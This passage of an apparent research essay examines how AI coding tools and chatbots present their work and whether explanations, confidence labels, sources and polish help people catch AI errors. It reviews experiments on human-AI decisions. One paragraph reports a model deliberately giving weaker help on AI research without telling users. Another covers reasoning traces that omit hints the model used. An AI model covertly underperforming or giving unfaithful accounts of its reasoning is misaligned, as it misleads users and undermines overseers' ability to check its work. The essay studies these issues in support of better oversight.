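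Cherny's main argument for dropping the file names was limited screen space, and his critics attacked this argument hardest. They accepted that nobody can read the full output of an hours-long run. But "Read 3 files" also takes up a line, and nobody in the thread could think of a decision that the number would help them make. Cherny replied that the team did not want to hide everything, so that users kept some understanding of what the model was doing. The patch fits up to three names on the same line, and for longer lists it gives the last name and the number of others. The writer Gwern, who had watched somebody else use the product, complained that it filled the screen with bouncing symbols and joke status words, and thought it had room for file names. Cherny also said that many terminals display large amounts of text slowly. Programmers replied that terminals had handled far more for decades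 and blamed Anthropic's own display software. Cherny said the team had just rewritten that software and could now show more by default.

Protection against copying mainly benefits the developer. Through distillation, a competitor can train its own model on another model's written reasoning and cheaply acquire some of its ability. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for withholding the raw reasoning. Several users in the April thread assumed that Anthropic had the same motive, though Cherny mentioned only latency and lack of interest. Fear of copying is a plausible reason to show summaries instead of the original reasoning, but it explains the April change poorly because a competitor who wanted the summaries could have switched them back on.

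A developer may also hide things to control what people do with its model. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would silently give weaker help with certain AI research. In a blog entry of 10 June, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Users can see when a file name is missing, but here they would have received ordinary-looking answers with no sign that anything was wrong.

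Product measures influence design more steadily, because they determine what a team builds. Wu described her team's measures in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's staff try each new feature first, and the team releases it to the public only if enough of them keep using it. The team tests the agent mainly on whether it makes the right decisions, fixes the bug fully and passes the software's own checks. It also tests for habits that annoy people, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

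Users benefit from all of this because they get features that people like and an agent that finishes its work. But none of the measures Wu named would measure whether a person noticed a mistake. A display that helped one user in fifty stop a bad run would barely change retention, and might lower it if the screen became busier for the other forty-nine. A team can therefore remove useful information without intending to keep users uninformed.

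### Interfaces designed for the model

Designers do measure comprehension closely when the user is a machine. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) treats language models as a new kind of user with needs of their own, and calls the commands and feedback through which a model operates a computer an "agent-computer interface". Yang, Jimenez and colleagues compared versions of this interface by counting how many of 300 software problems the model solved with each.

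With a file viewer that displayed 100 lines at a time, the model solved 18% of the problems. It solved 12.7% when the viewer displayed whole files and 14.3% when it displayed 30 lines. With a search tool that made it step through matches one by one, the model solved 12%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. The researchers judged how much information was too much by whether the user's work improved, a method that has lasted even though today's agents score far higher.

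Anthropic now does this continually. In March it made the line numbers that the model sees more compact and stopped resending unchanged files. In November it started resending them again, and in certain notices began showing the model only the start and end of very long commands. Wu told Willison that the team predicts how the model might misread its instructions by checking how a well-meaning person could. The team writes different instructions for different models, and has cut those for the newest by 80% after extensive testing.

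On 16 April Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply, which would give users less to read. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing the model's instructions line by line, and found that this one lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it four days after release, citing the damage to the model's coding. The text that informs users is also part of how the model works, and users got the longer text back because shortening it had hurt the model's performance.

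An equivalent test of the file-name display would plant mistakes in some runs, show half the users file names and the other half file counts, and record how many runs each group stopped in time. Cherny instead cited a month of use by staff and a general preference. Part of the difference is practical, since a model can work through hundreds of problems overnight, while people have to be recruited and paid and have limited patience. But it leaves designers knowing fairly exactly what helps the model understand a file, with much weaker evidence about what helps users understand the model.

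### The case for showing less

Most of the objectors wanted to see file names but not file contents, helper transcripts or, in some cases, reasoning. The chief technology officer wanted a few names in the first seconds and then nothing more. So Cherny's critics largely agreed with his principle of showing what matters and tucking the rest away, but disagreed with him about what matters. A longer display can make it harder to find the one line a user needs, and experiments are needed to test whether fuller records of an agent's work improve checking.

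A company can also move the checking from the user to automated review. Wu said that Anthropic was trying to reach a point where "humans don't need to be in the loop" of reviewing code. Her team gave up human review only for parts of the program where automated review had been catching every problem, and a person still approves changes to the core. After an incident, engineers add the faulty change to the tests that the automated reviewer must pass. This is a serious alternative to watching file names scroll past, and it can catch mistakes that no watcher would. But it took the team more than six months, and a customer working alone has nothing like it. In February, Cherny thought that better models might eventually justify hiding more, but said, "I don't think we're there yet."

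Displayed reasoning, however, may not reflect what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which a user quoted in Cherny's April thread, tested this by slipping hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, but users of later ones reported similar mismatches. One had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, and another had seen it list what it needed to look up and then not look it up.

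Someone who treats such reasoning as proof that an answer is sound can therefore be badly misled. The people in the thread mostly used it as a source of clues instead. If the reasoning shows that the model has taken "payment" to mean the wrong system, the user can correct it at once, whether or not the rest of the text accurately describes how the model works. A false clue leads to an unnecessary interruption.

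Doubts about a model's written reasoning don't justify hiding the names of the files it read. The software records each name when it opens the file, whatever the model writes about it. The names don't show whether the model understood what it read, but they reliably show where it looked.

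## Do explanations help people catch the machine's errors?

Some of the programmers who read Claude's written reasoning could see from it that the model had misunderstood them. Long before chatbots existed, researchers hoped that if an AI system gave its reasons, people could accept the answers that rested on good reasons and reject the others. This has sometimes worked. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions medical experts who examined a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They suspected that it had learned a false pattern because it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk.

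Researchers call this field explainable AI. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that most researchers in the field were building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. They borrowed the point from the designer Alan Cooper, who had argued that software is often hard to use because programmers design it to suit themselves. In a talk the following year, summarised in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), Miller said that researchers should judge explanations more by their effect on people than by their technical qualities. Someone about to act on a model's answer wants to know whether it is right, while an engineer repairing the model may want to know which inputs influenced it.

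### Explanations that made people agree

By 2020 several experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all of them the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone, the AI was right 87% of the time alone, and together they were right 75% of the time. Explanations would therefore have raised people's scores even if they only made people follow the AI's advice more often.

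Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted phrases that had influenced the AI. For the LSAT, it was an argument of one or two sentences.

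On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. But the averages for beer reviews and LSAT questions combine two opposite effects, because an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

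The highlights may have done harm partly because they were convenient. Among people who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. One review began with praise but ended negatively, so anyone who stopped at the highlighted opening would have missed the criticism. The LSAT explanations had a different problem. One of the researchers had written the arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length as those for right answers, so people had to find the flaw in the logic. Only 2% said they used the explanations to check the AI.

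Book reviews were the exception, where an explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it.

The researchers also tried an explanation that gave evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In each set of reviews, the AI was unsure about 25 and right about 18 of those, so the explanations mostly cast doubt on correct advice.

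### When checking is worth the effort

In the LSAT task, following an argument for an answer takes about as much effort as working out the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought this could explain why so many experiments had found no benefit from explanations, since people have little reason to read an explanation carefully if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies with 731 people to test what happens when checking becomes easier.

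Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the large mazes but made no detectable difference in the small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were slower to follow, and people given them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path. They did no better than people who had no explanation.

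Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between effort and benefit. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, do the task alone, or check the answer using the explanation. People tend to choose the option that gives them the most benefit for their effort, usually without consciously working it out. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking attractive to someone who would otherwise have accepted the answer.

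A small example with invented numbers shows how the same kind of explanation can matter on one maze and not on another. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the user thinks a right answer is worth 100 seconds of effort. Assume too that the user never makes a mistake when solving a maze or following a path. Write *B* for the value of a right answer, *p* for the chance that the AI is right, *s* for the time it takes to solve the maze and *c* for the time it takes to check the path. The three options are then worth:

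- accepting the answer = *p* × *B*
- solving the maze alone = *B* − *s*
- checking the path, and solving the maze only if the path is wrong = *B* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *s*

Solving the easy maze takes 10 seconds, and checking the path takes 8. Solving the hard maze takes 50 seconds. Checking a highlighted path through it takes 5 seconds because the wall crossing stands out, while following written directions takes 15.

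| | Accept | Solve alone | Check with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 80 | 50 | 85 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 80 | 50 | 75 |

On the easy maze, the user does best by not accepting the machine's answer blindly, with or without a highlighted path, so the path prevents no errors. On the hard maze without an explanation, the user's best choice is to accept the answer, and the user misses every error. Highlighting the path makes checking the answer the best choice, and the user catches the errors. Written directions take too much effort to follow, so the user goes back to accepting the answer.

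If this account is right, people should also check more when more depends on the answer. If a right answer were worth 200 seconds, even following the written directions would be worthwhile, with a value of 175 seconds compared with 160 for accepting the machine's answer. In the fourth study, 114 people worked on hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents. In the fifth, 76 people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

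If the AI in the example were right 99% of the time, accepting its answer on the hard maze would be worth 99, and checking the highlighted path only 94.5. Checking would be the better choice only if the user valued a right answer at more than 550 seconds. Someone who stops checking a very accurate system may therefore be making a sensible choice for themselves, but the calculation leaves out anyone else harmed by the mistakes.

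The maze was also an unusually favourable test, because a wrong answer always came with a visibly impossible path. In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But software that can find the impossible step can also reject the path by itself, so people are most needed for errors that software cannot mark.

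### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only as far as it lets that person verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

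Most explanations that researchers had tested described how the AI reached its answer and gave people no such check. Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with two explanations that both highlight a piece of text. In one, the AI gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that states it, so the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the other, the AI labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To find that out, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

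An explanation can also lead users to reject a right answer if the AI reached it by a bad argument. Even a user who recognises that the answer might still be right has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time. And sometimes no one can verify the answer when the decision is made. A judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can examine the factors behind it, but those factors do not establish what the defendant will do.

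Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five cases, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence also did better than people alone or the AI alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, which makes this weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

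They accept that verification comes in degrees, and that a path covering 90% of a maze would probably still help. A valid path proves that a way out exists, but an invalid one doesn't rule one out. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to the AI's choice would help very little, because the user would need to see the shortest path to each exit. The user also has to know what a valid solution looks like.

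On this view, an explanation need not describe how the AI worked. A justification that the AI writes afterwards is enough if it lets the user confirm the answer. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions, because an accurate account of the process may still help engineers find faults in a model or auditors assess it. The experts in the pneumonia case were examining a whole model in this way, not deciding whether to accept its prediction for one patient.

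The analyst with the wrong valuation shows how much the choice of explanation can matter. A note that the agent had used Excel's NPV function would be true but wouldn't help her notice the mistake. If the workbook showed the date to which its formula discounts the cash beside the date she had asked for, she could see the difference within seconds. But this would reveal only the kind of mistake someone had anticipated, so a misread instruction elsewhere in the workbook would need its own check.

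### People and AI compared with the better of the two

A person who is good at catching the AI's errors should make the combined result better than the AI's own. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested how often this happens by pooling 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

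People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better with AI than either did alone (*g* = 0.19), but this average is based on only 34 comparisons and was not significantly above zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

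Relative skill mattered even more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Bainbridge's objection to having operators check a computer that decides better than they do.

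AI explanations made no significant difference in the pooled experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to spend less effort on explanations and more on dividing the work so that people and AI each do what they do best. Their result is weaker evidence against explanations that people can verify, because if most of the experiments used explanations that Fok and Weld consider unhelpful, the average effect would be close to zero even if the few good ones worked.

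### Experiments with language models

Most of those experiments used older AI systems that picked from a fixed set of labels. A language model usually explains its answer in fluent prose without being asked, and users need no special training to read the explanation. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, so the second figure comes from far fewer experiments.

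This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The team treats the finding as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. It is also weak evidence about whether explanations help people catch errors. If the AI is better than the person, any explanation that makes the person follow the AI more often will raise their score, as in the experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised. Studies that report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers are more informative.

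Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of explanations with 308 people and a set of difficult factual questions. Each person saw answers attributed to a fictional chatbot, which the researchers had prepared using real chatbots in the summer of 2024. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong.) Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. People said they would probably ask one about 71% of the right answers without an explanation, and about 28% with one.

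Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Anyone who compared the two numbers could see that the answer was wrong, and several participants did. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This supports the verifiability argument, although only three explanations contained contradictions and those questions may have differed in other ways. The 69.7% agreement rate also shows how little people check, since those explanations disproved the answers they came with.

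In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what happens when people cannot check the answer at all. They gave high-school graduates problems from India's very difficult engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

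| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments but not for the model's reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones. People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments for and against. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a seven-point difference. Bansal and colleagues, with about 100 people in each group, had found no significant overall gain from two-sided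 explanations.

Participants' sense that they understood the AI was a poor sign that they did. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's reasoning. Yet a different model had written the argument afterwards, knowing only which answer it had to defend. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, and these judgments were right only 55.8% of the time.

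The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which again used LSAT questions. Eighty people each answered ten questions after seeing ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. People who saw only the AI's answers were correct on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. With explanations written by the model, this rose to 47.5%. Agreement with the AI's right answers also rose, from 62.5% to 89.2%, and overall accuracy went from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

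This goes against the older pattern, because the explanations helped with both right and wrong answers. The groups had only 20 people each, and the paper prints identical test results for accuracy and for error correction, so one is probably a mistake. Still, the gain in accuracy is large. Cohen and colleagues also tested the explanations that Bansal and colleagues had written, and these raised accuracy only to 55.5%. So something about the model's own explanations helped, though the experiment does not show what.

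The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The group shown explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of error correction, 16.2%, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance. In a separate study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

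A plausible reason for the difference is that some explanations are harder to check than others. An LSAT question gives the whole argument in words, so readers can compare each claim in the explanation with the text. With a verbal description of shapes, readers have to match words to a picture, much as they do with the written directions for the maze. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes that developers directly measure whether a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It reports that improving this score required adding outside information suited to the subject, which would give readers something to check the answer against.

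Even with the most helpful explanations on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on 40% of those questions and on half of the questions Palod and colleagues used, so neither experiment tested whether explanations help people catch rare errors.

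## How do confidence, sources and polish change what people accept?

People who don't read an explanation closely can still judge an answer by how sure the system sounds, how much it has written, whether it links to sources and how finished the result looks. Designers control most of these cues. A cue helps people catch errors only if it differs between right and wrong answers and people act on the difference.

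### Stated confidence

The most direct cue is a label showing how confident the AI is in its answer. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had solved only about 26%.

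On eight puzzles the confidence label was accurate, showing high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. On seven it was misleading, and on the other five it showed medium confidence. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was accurate but by only 2 points when it was misleading, and the 2-point gain could be due to chance.

The labels did the most harm when they marked right advice as low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues found that when people started with a wrong answer and then received right advice, they stayed wrong 0.53 times as often as they corrected themselves if the advice carried high confidence, and 5.96 times as often if it carried low confidence. When people started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, they abandoned their answer 0.46 times as often as they kept it if the advice carried high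 confidence, and 0.14 times as often if it carried low confidence. High confidence made wrong advice more persuasive, but most people who started with the right answer still kept it.

Participants also rated advice as more useful when it was labelled high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale, against 1.87 for low confidence). Whether the label was accurate affected the ratings much less (2.21 against 2.09). A company that used such ratings to tune its product would therefore have an incentive to make it sound confident.

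Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles themselves. The experiment also treats every confident wrong answer as a faulty label. In a real system, some confident wrong answers are unavoidable, because answers given with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten.

### What calibration does and doesn't provide

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers with a score of 70% are correct. Suppose three AI systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. All three are strong on the same 80 questions, where each gets 76 right, and weak on the other 20, where each gets 4 right. They differ only in the confidence scores they display.

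| System | Score on the 80 strong answers | Score on the 20 weak answers | Calibration error | How often a right answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 50% |
| B | 95% | 20% | 0 points | 87.5% |
| C | 99% | 60% | 11.2 points | 87.5% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share of answers that are right, weighted by the number of answers. For system C it is 0.8 × (99 − 95) + 0.2 × (60 − 20) = 11.2 points. The last column shows discrimination, or how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half.

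System A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers to check. With system B, a user who checks the 20 answers marked 20% will find 16 of the 20 errors. System C ranks the answers as B does, but a user who checks only answers scored below 50% will check nothing. A useful display therefore needs both good discrimination and good calibration. Even system B scores four wrong answers at 95%, and a confident label makes people more likely to accept those errors.

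Language models produce numbers that could support such a display. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, calculated confidence from the probabilities that three models, all from before 2025, assigned to possible answers. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. People read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates ranked the right answer higher in only 59% to 60% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, so the explanations left out some information that would have helped them. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

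Asking a chatbot how sure it is gives a less dependable number. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Google's Gemini played the drawing game Pictionary very badly but overrated its performance. One of the researchers still recommends asking, because an answer given with low confidence probably shouldn't be trusted. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones, while written explanations made no significant difference.

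### "I'm not sure, but"

Most chatbots express doubt in words instead of scores. An early test of such wording, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For some of these people, half the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

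| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's unclear, but…" on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | (58.4% gave the same answer) | 74.2% |

The first-person wording significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The researchers added the phrases at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers that expressed doubt (75.7%) as on those that didn't (73.6%). Seeing some doubt seems to have made them more careful with every answer, which helped because the AI was wrong so often. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same random doubt could easily make people less accurate.

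The first-person wording improved accuracy the most, but it also made people less willing to use the system. Willingness fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, a drop that did not occur with the impersonal wording.

Steyvers and colleagues studied wording that does match the model's confidence. They had people rate answers introduced with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then kept only the ratings where the phrase fitted the model's own probabilities. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. The questions were hard and on specialist subjects. When people departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues gave them no way to act on their doubts. In the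 Copilot experiment, people could search, and those in the first-person group reported doing so for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the plain ones.

### Length and speed

The same study varied the length of the explanations. The shortest version had no explanation, only the answer and the phrase about certainty, and was typically nine words long. Short explanations were 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model. People were more confident in the answer with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still with a long one, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave the right answer the higher rating in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

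People treated length as a sign of knowledge, though it could not have been one, because the researchers had controlled it by instructing the model to use few words or giving it no such instruction. Most people lacked the expertise to judge the extra text, so it gave them more to be impressed by but little they could check.

Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots write such long answers because of how they are trained. Psychologists have found that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which would reward length. If so, training chatbots to give users what they like has also made errors harder to notice.

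Speed has a similar effect. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes an experiment in which participants watched people or AI systems make decisions and judged how confident each one was. They took a quick response as a sign of confidence, even when it wasn't. A chatbot's response time also depends on things unrelated to the answer, such as how busy the company's servers are. A vendor that makes its product faster may therefore also make it seem more confident.

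### Links to sources

Readers can follow a link to check an answer, which they can't do with a confidence score. Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations also tested the effect of sources by giving some answers three clickable ones. The researchers had found the sources real, relevant and mostly accurate, including those attached to wrong answers.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
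|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding sources to a bare answer moved people in the right direction both times, which few other cues have done. But most chatbots also give an explanation, and people who saw both sources and an explanation agreed with wrong answers almost as often as people who saw only the answer. The sources roughly cancelled the harm from the explanation.

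The sources might have helped more if people had opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, and people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question, but they chose to click, so they may have been more careful anyway. More than six in ten still answered wrong after opening a page that probably contradicted their answer.

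For people who don't click, a link is another sign of credibility. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more believable, and 29 said they had gone against the AI because it gave none. Even when the AI was wrong, sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. One participant in the Copilot experiment took a link's title as confirmation if it seemed to agree with the answer.

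Whether a link is a sign that a claim is correct depends on the product. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate citations and statements that the cited pages did not support. Their own experiment used good sources, so it shows what links can do under favourable conditions. If a chatbot adds links to false claims as often as to true ones, only the content of the linked pages can help readers tell which claims are true.

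### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A score or a hedge applies to a whole answer, so the reader has to work out which part might be wrong. Highlighting can narrow this down to one number. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested highlighting with people choosing delivery vehicles, who used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5 to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length.

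In the first experiment, with 90 people, the AI tool was faster than ordinary search and people liked it better. Their decisions were about as accurate with either, as long as the AI tool's information was right. For the last pair, the researchers picked a Toyota for which the tool tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task required the figure with the seats folded down. This made the car with the most room appear to have the least, and people relied too heavily on the wrong figure.

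In a second experiment, some people saw colour-coded highlighting on information that was likely to be wrong, based on the model's confidence. They spotted wrong information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures, including people's experience of the tool, hardly changed. This is a better trade-off than most cues offer, plausibly because the colour shows people which cargo figures are doubtful, and each takes a minute to look up.

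Highlighting low-confidence numbers helps only when the model was unsure of what it got wrong. In the valuation workbook, the final figure was wrong because the agent had left out a step. The highlighting might have left that figure unmarked, and an analyst could easily assume an unmarked figure was safe.

### Finished appearance

People may also ask fewer questions about work that looks complete. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of this in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. An AI classifier checked each conversation for behaviours such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning. About one conversation in eight produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

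| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
| Refining the result over several turns | +9.7 points |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |

People who wanted a finished product put more work into describing it but were slightly less likely to challenge what they got. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the polished appearance caused the difference. Anthropic suggests that people might ask for finished products mostly when facts matter less, as in designing a screen layout, or that they might test the result outside the conversation, for instance by running the code, so the data would miss it.

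In September, Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* gave some support to the second possibility. Just over half of the 129 people interviewed, all of whom had signed up for Anthropic's courses, described checking Claude's output against something outside the chat, such as a source document, a test, a colleague or another AI system. A count based on the chat alone would miss most of this checking. But the participants were volunteers, mostly daily users, describing their own good habits, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower. The difficulty they named most often, ahead of lack of time, was knowing too little about the subject, which leaves people with little besides appearance to judge by.

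Appearance is a poor guide to whether work is correct, as the spreadsheet agents' tidy but wrong workbooks showed. When a person makes a document, a careful layout at least suggests that they spent time on it. An agent can produce the same layout in minutes, whether or not the content fits the request.

### What overreliance looks like in a chat

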